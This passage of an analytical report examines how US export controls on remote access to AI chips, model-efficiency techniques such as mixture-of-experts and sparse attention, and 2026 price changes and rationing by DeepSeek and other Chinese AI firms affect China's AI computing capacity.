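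A second requirement covers all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of chips being diverted there. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this second requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to provide a Chinese firm with more than the threshold.

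The bureau will review applications from data centres that serve Chinese firms case by case, so the rule could amount to anything from a near-ban to a registration system. It also leaves a large gap because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

### Does the rule separate training from inference?

The licence rule mostly treats training models and running them alike. The bureau's summary describes the aim as making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, but its fuller explanation covers computing power for "training or running" them. The licence test depends on how much computing power a customer gets and where its parent company is based. A firm that rents 2,000 H100s only to answer chatbot questions needs a licence, as does one that trains a model on them.

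The exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show someone. Running one is a form of inference, and the exception is valuable to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same chips could run a chatbot the next day, and the bureau would have to rely on data centre operators to notice the switch.

The rule also covers services for people outside China, because it applies based on who receives the data centre's computing power, wherever the end users are. For example, it covers a Chinese company that uses more than 758 H100s in Malaysia to run a chatbot for Indonesians. This may be the rule's largest direct effect on inference, since little traffic from users in China is served abroad.

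Chinese models can still spread without Chinese companies running them. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the rule does not restrict models by origin. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure gives these models a platform. An American provider can therefore keep serving a DeepSeek model to customers in Berlin. DeepSeek then keeps its influence over developers but loses much of the revenue.

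### First effects on loans and deliveries

Within days, bankers at five institutions responded by freezing work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy NVIDIA chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Aolani says it is working with regulators and lenders to deliver the project in compliance with the new rule.

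Bloomberg then counted four loans totalling $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). The largest is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, where lenders have postponed their checks, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停*, 2026). One bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, and a fund withdrew from a $300 million loan for a data centre in Thailand. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused its plan to list in the US.

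Lenders have also become cautious about projects with less obvious links to China. They are asking whether Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that has not yet drawn on a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion, can legally import and use its chips, according to another Reuters story, AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). They are also asking whether a planned site in South Korea needs a licence because it would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

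No one had reported a cancelled deal by late November, and bankers told Reuters that they were not leaving the market. Companies in Asia and the Pacific borrowed $36.9 billion for data centres between January and December 2, 45% more than in 2025. But nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of its effect. Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

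Deliveries have slowed too. NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues write that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. On November 23, the Commerce Department placed seven Southeast Asian entities under export restrictions, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers.

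Chinese firms can keep using the chips they were renting in early November until at least the February deadline, so the growth that the Institute for Progress projected for 2027 is more at risk than the million H100-equivalents already in use.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) estimates how US policy could change the gap between the computing power installed in the US and the total available to Chinese firms, including rented capacity.

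In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms keep renting American computing power, but only through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 exports. For each scenario, Rhodium Group tests both a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production.

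| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented computing power | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030, Chinese production matters just as much as US policy. Under strict enforcement, fast production growth cuts the gap from 17 times to 5, the same gap a deal would leave if production grew slowly. US policy also makes more difference if production grows slowly, with strict enforcement leaving a gap 3.4 times as large as a deal would, compared with 1.7 times if production grows quickly.

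Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the US from committing to either. Even the deal requires the US to close off smuggling and unregulated renting first, since Chinese firms would otherwise have little reason to use the approved cloud companies.

These gaps compare China with the US, so they are more useful for judging the race to train frontier models than whether China can serve its own users. If US computing power grew fivefold by 2030 while the gap widened from 6 times to 17 times, Chinese firms would still have about 75% more computing power than at the start. But at the recent pace, Chinese demand grows by more than 75% in a single year, even by the narrow token count.

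## How far can efficient models and better serving stretch the chips?

On ordinary chatbot traffic, the most efficient Chinese models of 2026 need roughly a third of the chips that DeepSeek's models needed in early 2025. For software agents with long histories, they could need less than a tenth. Better serving software adds smaller gains, most of which a provider can make only once. But China's token use has grown faster than chatbot efficiency, and cheaper tokens encourage still more use.

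### Using a small part of the model for each token

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, a small router picks a few blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token. The arithmetic per token depends only on these active parameters, which make up 5.5% of V3, so a model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 18 times as much.

The newer figures below come from two DeepSeek technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and from a page by the Chinese developer Z.ai, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

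| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 8 in prefill, 16 in decode | 1.4% and 2.9% |

This design saves arithmetic but not memory capacity, because the next token may need any of the experts. Even at half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fills the memory of ten H100s before the system stores any user's data.

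Smaller models also lose some quality. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning if it can think for longer, but it does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Longer thinking produces more output tokens, which cancels part of the saving.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, uses fewer parameters to read a prompt than to write a response. Its lower 20 layers process the whole prompt, and its upper 20 layers take their stored results from the lower layers' output, so most prompt tokens can skip most of the work in the upper half. DeepSeek chose this design for agents, which read far more than they write. It says the base model matches V4-Pro's base model on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters, but attributes this partly to better training data.

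### Comparing each token with fewer earlier ones

A model's attention layers compare each token with earlier ones to find out which are relevant. With full attention, a token that follows L others needs L comparisons, so the cost of a whole text grows with the square of its length. Sparse attention limits the full comparison to k selected tokens. A small component called an indexer makes the selection by scoring every earlier token more cheaply. The cost for each new token is then:

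full attention = L

sparse attention = k + c × L

Here c is the compute needed for one indexer score as a fraction of that needed for one full comparison. The model that introduced DeepSeek's version uses a k of 2,048 (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the indexer as using about a tenth as much compute per operation as the main attention, so 0.1 is a reasonable illustrative value for c.

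The indexer still processes every earlier token, so it accounts for most of the computation on very long texts. Bai and colleagues found that neighbouring layers share 70–100% of the tokens they select, which makes most of the indexing redundant. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 runs one indexer for every four layers and reuses its selection in the other three, which cuts c to an average of 0.025. Tencent's Hy4 uses the same method, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka.

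| Earlier tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention | Sparse, with shared indexer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (average in DeepSeek's service, February 2025) | 5,000 | 2,548 | 2,173 |
| 119,000 (median step of a coding agent) | 119,000 | 13,948 | 5,023 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 102,048 | 27,048 |

Sparse attention therefore saves much more on long agent jobs than on short chats. The whole model saves less than the table shows, because attention is only part of the computation. Z.ai says the shared indexer cuts GLM-5.2's total operations per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens.

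Measured speeds improve even less. Bai and colleagues removed three quarters of the indexers from a 30-billion-parameter model. With 200,000 tokens of input, prefill time fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and a single user's output speed rose from 58 to 86 tokens a second. With 10,000 tokens, prefill time fell only from 0.57 to 0.45 seconds. When they removed half the indexers from the much larger GLM-5, the whole system ran about 1.2 times as fast.

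Quality seems to fall only slightly if developers don't push the method too far. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. The experimental version scored about the same as its predecessor on standard tests and four points higher on an outside test of long documents. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) examines sharing each indexer across several layers of V3.2. When a quarter of the indexers remained and were trained to serve the extra layers, scores on three long-text benchmarks changed by −2.0 to +0.2 points, within the margin of error. When one in 32 remained, two of the scores fell by 5 to 6 points with this training, and one fell by 30 without it.

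V4 goes further by merging groups of earlier tokens before comparing the current token with them. At a context of a million tokens, according to the technical report, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its KV cache, and V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. With a short context, attention takes little compute and most of the arithmetic comes from the active parameters. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion, so V4-Pro probably needs about a third more arithmetic per token in a short chat.

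### Fitting more conversations into memory

Sparse attention alone doesn't solve the memory problem, because the system must keep every earlier token's results in case the indexer selects them later. Bai and colleagues measured output with each chip's memory full of requests. Even with sparse attention, a chip produced 2,700 tokens a second when each request had 10,000 tokens of history but only 197 when each had 200,000. Longer histories left room for fewer requests at once.

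Some of V4's layers merge the results of a few tokens into one entry and compare each new token with only a selection of the entries. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and compare each new token with all the merged entries. Merging can lose detail, so every layer also keeps the most recent tokens in full. V4 stores most of the cache at 8 bits instead of 16, which nearly halves its remaining size.

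V4.1-Flash also shares the cache between layers and stores it at 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash. In V3 it took about 70 kilobytes. At the coding agent's median of 119,000 tokens, that adds up to 8.3 gigabytes in V3 and about 0.1 in V4.1-Flash. A chip with 40 gigabytes free can hold four such histories in V3's format and more than 370 in V4.1-Flash's. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit storage reduces quality only marginally.

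With a smaller cache, the same amount of China's scarce HBM can serve more long conversations, and slower chips lose less time fetching data. V4.1-Flash also needs only about an eighth as much ordinary memory or disk space as V4-Flash to store results for reuse. A provider can therefore keep more of them and spend less chip time recomputing them during prefill.

### Fewer bits and guessed tokens

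Quantisation means storing or processing numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the parameters take up and the amount of data the chip has to fetch. It also speeds up the arithmetic if the chip has circuits for the smaller format. However, using fewer bits introduces rounding errors, which can make the model's answers worse.

The 910C doesn't support DeepSeek's 8-bit format, so for the tests in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei converted R1 to 8-bit integers without retraining it. Across 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored at most 0.73 points below DeepSeek's own service, and on some it scored higher. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would perform on long agent tasks, where small errors can accumulate.

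V4 stores its experts at 4 bits, which halves their memory again. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips, because they multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek says future hardware could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

Multi-token prediction speeds up decode without changing the answer. A small added module predicts one or more tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps the correct ones. If the module predicts one token ahead and is right 70% of the time, as Huawei assumed in its tests, each pass produces 1.7 tokens on average. The chip reads the parameters from memory once per pass, so it reads about 41% less parameter data per token. But each pass does the arithmetic for two tokens, which is about 18% more per token produced. The method therefore helps most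 when memory bandwidth is the limit.

V3 already had such a module, and V4 uses the same configuration, so part of this saving predates 2025. Z.ai says GLM-5.2's improved module increases the number of tokens accepted at a time by up to 20%.

### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. For inference, it matters most when a firm uses a large model to train a smaller one. If the large model has 37 billion active parameters and the smaller one has 7 billion in total, the smaller one needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token. Its weights take up 7 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so it fits on almost any AI chip. The smaller model usually stores less knowledge and handles unusual problems worse, but it may be good enough for sorting messages or answering routine questions.

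DeepSeek also uses distillation to combine several models into one. For V3.2, it trained specialists in mathematics, programming, agent tasks and other fields, then trained a single model on the data they produced. The combined model scored only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This saves chips because one busy model can be served more efficiently than six that split the same traffic.

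In political debate, distillation usually means training on the outputs of American models. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can avoid much of the cost of producing good training data. American companies forbid customers to train competing models this way, and in January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so.

Distillation from American models, in which a Chinese firm trains its own model on their outputs, matters much more for development than for inference. It affects how quickly the firm can build a good model, but the finished model takes as many chips to run as any other of the same design. If American firms blocked all such training, existing Chinese models would cost no more to run than before. Distillation can still save chips indirectly if a better teacher model makes a small model good enough to replace a large one.

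### Separate machines and Huawei's test results

If one machine handles both prefill and decode, one user's long document can delay everyone else's answers on that machine. Large providers therefore use separate groups of chips for the two stages. They can size each group to match the traffic and use chips with slower memory for prefill. The split doesn't affect answer quality, but the prefill chips have to send each user's KV cache to the decode chips. *Efficient LLM Serving on Commodity GPU Clusters with Data-Reduced Cross-Instance Orchestration* (Du, Zhang and colleagues) reports that this takes fast connections, which many ordinary clusters lack.

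Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company, tested the arrangement on a CloudMatrix384 supernode. They ran R1 on 256 of its 910C chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each prefill chip processed 5,655 tokens a second. Each decode chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, with each user waiting just under 50 milliseconds per token. Both rates were higher than those of DeepSeek's live service on H800s in February 2025.

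In a fairer comparison, against DeepSeek's own test runs on H800s, the 910C reached 72% of the H800's speed in prefill and 84% in decode. The paper's higher prefill figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes work is perfectly balanced between experts.

If the 910C lost as much speed in live service as the H800 did, serving the narrow national count of 175 trillion tokens a day would take about 500,000 910Cs, compared with 410,000 H800s. A firm would need good engineers to manage with even that many, because the chip's designers tuned the software for this test. Still, the results show that Huawei's 2025 chips can serve a large model nearly as well as an H800.

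DeepSeek has since released software that lets chips calculate while they exchange data. It divides the experts into small groups, so that chips can work on one group while data for the next arrives. DeepSeek measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as without this overlap, and tested the method on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips. By DeepSeek's formula, a link of 50 gigabytes per second is fast enough to keep communication from slowing a chip that performs about 307 trillion operations per second. Slow links are therefore less of a handicap for inference, although link speed was one of the original targets of the US controls.

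### Alibaba's pooling system

A provider can also waste chips by reserving them for models that few people use. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service. About 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of the service's 30,000 chips. Bursts of demand for a popular model sometimes exceeded the capacity reserved for it.

Sharing chips is harder than it sounds because answers take a long time. If requests arrive at random, the expected number of models with a request in progress is:

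active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

With 100 models (M), 0.037 requests a second for each model (λ) and an average of 16.79 seconds per answer (T), about 47 models are active at any time. If a chip can switch models only between answers, the provider needs about 47 chips to handle a total of 3.7 requests a second. One or a few chips could handle that load if all the requests were for the same model.

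Aegaeon, a system built by Alibaba and Peking University, can switch between models mid-answer. It moves one model's intermediate results out of the chip's memory, loads another model, and returns to the first before that model's users notice much delay. Reusing parts of the running software and loading models in advance cut the switching delay by up to 97%, to less than a second. In laboratory tests, one chip could serve up to seven models.

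Alibaba then tried Aegaeon on live traffic for more than three months. The trial covered 47 models, of which 28 had 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and 19 had 32 to 72 billion. These models had previously run on 1,192 dedicated H20s, and Aegaeon served them with 213, or 82% fewer. Over 70 hours of monitoring, average chip utilisation was 48%, up from 13–34% before, and the team saw no missed response targets.

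The 82% saving comes from a before-and-after trial on models that averaged one request every 27 seconds, so it does not apply to Alibaba's whole fleet. If Aegaeon saved the same share of all the chips reserved for rarely used models, it would free about 14.5% of the fleet, or some 4,350 of the 30,000 chips. The method does little for popular models that already keep their chips busy. In laboratory tests with the strictest response targets, Aegaeon lost its advantage over a simpler system that keeps two models on each chip.

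### Why some data centres stood idle

The same imbalance existed nationally. Local governments, state-backed firms and property investors launched more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. TechRadar cites Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Tom's Hardware describes many sites as idle or running at 20–30% of capacity.

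These figures are rough, and people sometimes quote them alongside an even lower one that instead measures the use of central processors, which do ordinary computing. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) puts that rate below 5% for privately held servers.

Speculation and competition between local governments drove much of the construction, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Many projects counted on demand from state companies and government agencies, which bought less computing power than expected. Others were planned for training when demand was moving to inference.

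Even a data centre in Malaysia would add little delay for chatbots, so in their case the distance between remote sites and users, which reports also cite as a cause, is a weak explanation.

The quality of the clusters was probably a larger problem. Spreading a large model over many chips, as DeepSeek does, works poorly when the connections between them are slow. Some sites have NVIDIA chips and others have Huawei's, and software written for one must be changed to run on the other. Beijing plans to link underused sites into a national network that sells their spare capacity, but the Tom's Hardware article *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names delay and mixed hardware as the main obstacles.

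A company like ByteDance could therefore run short of good chips while a provincial data centre had no customers. Most of the evidence for idle sites comes from 2024 and 2025. Token use has grown many times over since then, so some of the spare capacity is probably in use by now. The rest could help with small models and work that can wait, but it is a poor substitute for new chips in one large, well-connected cluster.

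### What the savings do to the chip estimate

The table applies the new designs to the earlier estimate of how many H800-class chips China would need. It keeps DeepSeek's February 2025 traffic mix except in the coding-agent rows. It scales prefill and decode with each model's active parameters and assumes that chips still run at the same fraction of their peak speed.

| Model | Chips for 175 trillion tokens a day (millions) | Chips for 500 trillion tokens a day (millions) |
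|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.41 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all traffic from coding agents | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all traffic from coding agents | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Moving ordinary traffic from V3 to V4.1-Flash would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.9. For coding agents, the factor is about 16, because V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more operations per output token at a million tokens of context than at 4,000, while V3 had to read gigabytes of history for each output token. The agent figure is a theoretical upper limit. It assumes that moving cached results between storage and chips takes no extra time, and real speedups are rarely as large as the reduction in operations.

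V4.1-Flash was released 19 months after DeepSeek's measured day. Over that time, a 2.9-fold saving works out to about twofold a year, and a 16-fold saving to nearly sixfold a year. The narrow token count has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year and the broad count almost 16-fold. At those rates, token growth would cancel out the 2.9-fold saving in about 15 months by the narrow count and in less than five months by the broad one.

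The narrow token count rose almost sixfold in the year to June 2026, while China's AI computing capacity grew 2.8-fold. If the share of capacity used for inference stayed the same, each unit handled about twice as many tokens as a year earlier. That is roughly consistent with the twofold annual gain from model design, although more caching or busier chips could also explain it. Efficiency gains were about as important as new chips that year, and China needed both to handle the growth in tokens.

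The cost of a given job has fallen quickly. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800, and by the same calculation as in the table, a coding agent's day of 7 million tokens would cost about 21 cents of chip time on V3 and just over 1 cent on V4.1-Flash. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis on how firms buy and sell AI, finds that over a longer period the price of a given level of model ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

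But the tasks people use models for also change. When a firm moves from short answers to agents, it can end up using more chips even as its cost per token falls sharply.

### Cheaper tokens and the rebound effect

In economics, the rebound effect is the extra use that follows an efficiency gain. When that extra use exceeds the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

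The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency improves by a factor f, prices fall just as much and the elasticity ε stays constant, then:

tokens used = f^ε × previous use

chips needed = f^(ε − 1) × previous number

For a threefold efficiency gain:

| Elasticity | Token use | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | 42% fewer |
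| 1.0 | 3 times as much | no change |
| 1.1 | 3.3 times as much | 12% more |
| 1.2 | 3.7 times as much | 25% more |

The best evidence for language models comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its preliminary estimates of short-run elasticity are just above one, which Demirer and colleagues say leaves limited scope for the Jevons paradox. An elasticity of one should ease fears of an explosion in demand for chips, but it also means that cheaper tokens don't free any chips.

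Other evidence is less direct because it concerns rented computers in general. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent cloud study. At an elasticity of 0.5, efficiency gains would free a substantial share of the chips.

For China, even the language-model estimate is only a rough guide. The data come from business customers and developers, many of them outside China, while many Chinese users chat for free and pay nothing per token. Some of the measured response may also come from customers switching between models, which doesn't increase total demand. On the other hand, short-run estimates miss uses that people invent later. For example, cheap million-token contexts make it practical for an agent to work through a whole archive or run for days, but last year's data would not include demand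 from firms that had not yet tried this.

An elasticity near one therefore seems a reasonable working assumption, though there is a good chance that the long-run figure is higher. On that assumption, efficiency lets China get far more AI use from each chip but doesn't end the competition for chips. Controls on chip supply would still limit total use, but at a higher level. If demand stopped growing for other reasons, today's efficiency methods could turn a shortage into a surplus within a year or two.

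### Why efficiency doesn't close the gap with American firms

American firms can use nearly all of these methods too. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. DeepSeek publishes its models, its papers and much of its code, so an American cloud company can copy an improvement within weeks. If both countries double the tokens they get from each chip, the ratio between their capacities stays the same.

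An efficiency gain that everyone shares leaves Chinese developers just as far behind in training, because a lab with ten times the chips can still run ten times as many experiments. But it can ease a shortage in deployment, where Chinese companies only need enough capacity to serve their own users.

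## What evidence is there that Chinese AI services are rationed?

Chinese AI companies openly rationed some of their services in 2026. They capped sales, set quotas and raised prices, mostly for coding agents and large models. DeepSeek blamed a shortage of high-end computing power. Everyday chatbots stayed free. It is harder to tell how much US export controls contributed, because American companies also raised prices and limited use that year.

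### Caps, quotas and outages up to April 2026

In an early case in February 2025, just after its R1 model had made it famous, DeepSeek stopped developers from adding money to their accounts for nearly three weeks, citing a shortage of server capacity. DeepSeek later published one day of traffic data, but that day was only days after it lifted the ban, so the data may understate developers' demand.

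A broader wave followed a year later. Most of the entries below come from the machine-written digest of Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Li and Cash reported the February price rise for Reuters. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model.

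| When (2026) | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January | Zhipu | Limited sales of its coding plan to 20% of their earlier level |
| February 12 | Zhipu | Raised the plan's price by at least 30% for new subscribers |
| Spring Festival | ByteDance | Switched off a Doubao phone feature to save chips and prevent failures |
| Spring Festival | Alibaba | Suspended non-essential work in its Qwen unit to free computing power for AI models |
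| Late March | DeepSeek | Suffered an outage of nearly 12 hours |
| April 13 | Zhipu | Refunded coding-plan users |
| April | Alibaba Cloud | Stopped selling its basic coding package, while the premium one often sold out |
| By April 21 | MiniMax, Moonshot | Had overloaded or suspended API services |
| By April 21 | ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | Set periodic quotas for heavy users of their cloud services |

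Zhipu said it raised prices to cope with rapid growth in users. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also pointed to agents such as OpenClaw, which need tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. Coding plans charge a fixed fee, so a subscriber who switches from asking questions to running agents can use far more chip time for the same price. Neither the sales cap nor the February price rise reduced use by existing subscribers.

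Zhipu's cap and Alibaba Cloud's withdrawn package are the best evidence of a shortage, because both companies turned away customers who wanted to pay. But either company could have raised its price until demand fell to what it could serve. A company that wants market share may keep its price low and leave some customers waiting, so a sold-out package partly reflects the company's choice of price.

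The DeepSeek outage is weaker evidence. It lasted twelve hours, longer than the busiest part of a day, so a technical fault seems at least as likely a cause as a shortage of chips.

ByteDance restricted some use over the Spring Festival, which may help explain why Doubao's peak during the television gala was so modest. Caixin's digest describes model training as Alibaba's priority. Alibaba had to choose between training and other work even though it has one of China's largest stocks of chips.

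### DeepSeek's prices from April to November 2026

The record is longer for DeepSeek's V4 models, because the company publishes its API prices and often explains changes to them. The table lists prices in yuan per million output tokens.

| Date (2026) | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | DeepSeek's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | 24 | 2 | "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (for Pro) |
| May 23 | 6 | 2 | None |
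| Announced June 29 for mid-July, but not introduced | 12 peak, 6 off-peak | 4 peak, 2 off-peak | "better distribution of resources" |
| August 17 | 27 peak, 13.5 off-peak | 9 peak, 4.5 off-peak | "to allocate resources more reasonably" |
| September 10 | Withdrawn on September 14 | 8 peak, 4 off-peak (V4.1-Flash) | A more efficient model design |

When V4 launched in April, V4-Pro cost 12 times as much per output token as V4-Flash, although it uses only 3.8 times as many active parameters. DeepSeek may have charged more because Pro is the better model, but the gap is also consistent with its statement that it had too little high-end capacity to offer Pro widely. DeepSeek said it expected Pro's price to fall sharply once large numbers of Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes became available in the second half of the year.

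In May, within a month of launching V4‑Pro, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on the model permanent and did not disclose whether more Ascend chips had made this possible, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026). The promised supernodes were still months away. DeepSeek may have had more capacity than it expected, or too few customers willing to pay the original price of 24 yuan. If its chips had been busy all day at that price, it would have had little reason to cut it so deeply.

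In June 2026, DeepSeek told customers that it would double prices at peak times, from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) dates the announcement to June 29. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) interprets the plan as a sign that DeepSeek runs short of chips when many customers use its API at once. Days before the announcement, the company had presented DSpark, a system that it said could speed up responses by as much as 85% with less reliance on top-end chips.

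Higher prices during the working day in China are good evidence that capacity was tight at those hours. A programmer working nine to five in New York would pay the off-peak price all day. But any company with a fixed number of chips and uneven demand has a reason to charge more when demand is high, whether or not export controls limit its purchases.

The surcharge depended on the full release of V4, which came almost a month late. On August 13, V4-Pro's output still cost 6 yuan, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版来了！尚未公布调价方案* (2026). By then DeepSeek had also announced a substantial price increase, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026).

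DeepSeek's new prices in August were much higher than those in the June plan. Output from both models became 4.5 times as expensive at peak hours and 2.25 times as expensive at other times. TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) lists all the prices.

The off-peak price rise is harder to explain by daytime crowding, because if chips were idle at night, a higher night price would leave even more of them idle. DeepSeek might have been short of chips day and night, or wanted more revenue. It could also have had other work for the chips, since in 2025 it moved some machines to research and training at night.

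The price of cached input rose most. For V4-Pro, it went from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 yuan at peak hours, a 12-fold increase, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026). The increase affects coding agents most. With the token mix that TraceLab found, an agent that uses 7 million tokens a day would have cost about 1.2 yuan a day to run on V4-Pro before the rise, and about 5.3 yuan at the new peak prices.

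In September, less than a month later, DeepSeek replaced both models with V4.1-Flash and cut prices. 第一财经 reports off-peak prices of 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output, all of which double at peak hours. The coding agent's day of work would now cost about 1.1 yuan at peak hours, slightly less than on V4-Pro before August.

A customer who used V4-Pro evenly around the clock now pays less than in the spring, while one who used V4-Flash the same way pays more. Seven of the 24 hours are peak hours. The V4-Pro customer would have paid 6 yuan per million output tokens in July, an average of 17.4 yuan in late August and 5.2 yuan after the switch. For the V4-Flash customer, the price went from 2 to 5.8 to 5.2 yuan, which is still more than twice the July price, though for a more capable model.

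### Did Ascend 950 deliveries bring the promised price cut?

By late November, Ascend 950 deliveries had not led to the price cut that DeepSeek promised for V4-Pro. Prices fell in September, but DeepSeek (2026) credited the model's design and didn't mention Huawei's chips. DeepSeek also kept peak pricing to balance demand. Huawei, meanwhile, had raised the price of the 950DT.

DeepSeek stopped serving V4-Pro before it could use new chips to make the model cheaper. Since September 14, it has sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charged the lower price, and it will do so until it releases V4.1-Pro. DeepSeek's release list (2026), whose latest entry is from November 13, does not include V4.1-Pro.

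Withdrawing V4-Pro also saved chips, because V4.1-Flash needs only about a quarter as many for the same ordinary traffic, by the earlier estimate. DeepSeek says the new model came out ahead on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties, so most customers probably lost little. But a shortage of high-end chips could help explain why the company has not offered a larger model on its API for more than two months.

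The later changes were small. In October, DeepSeek (2026) released an improved V4.1-Flash without announcing new token prices. It also introduced a charge of $0.75 per 1,000 web searches that a model makes while it works, starting at the end of the month. On November 18, it dropped that charge for searches and page retrievals made during a model call, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek API 定价调整*. Search relies much less on AI chips than the models do, so changes to the search charge are weak evidence about chip supply.

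A better test will come when Huawei delivers the 160,000 950DT chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants. If chips are the main limit, DeepSeek should then have less need for a peak surcharge and more capacity to run a large model.

### Other explanations for the higher prices

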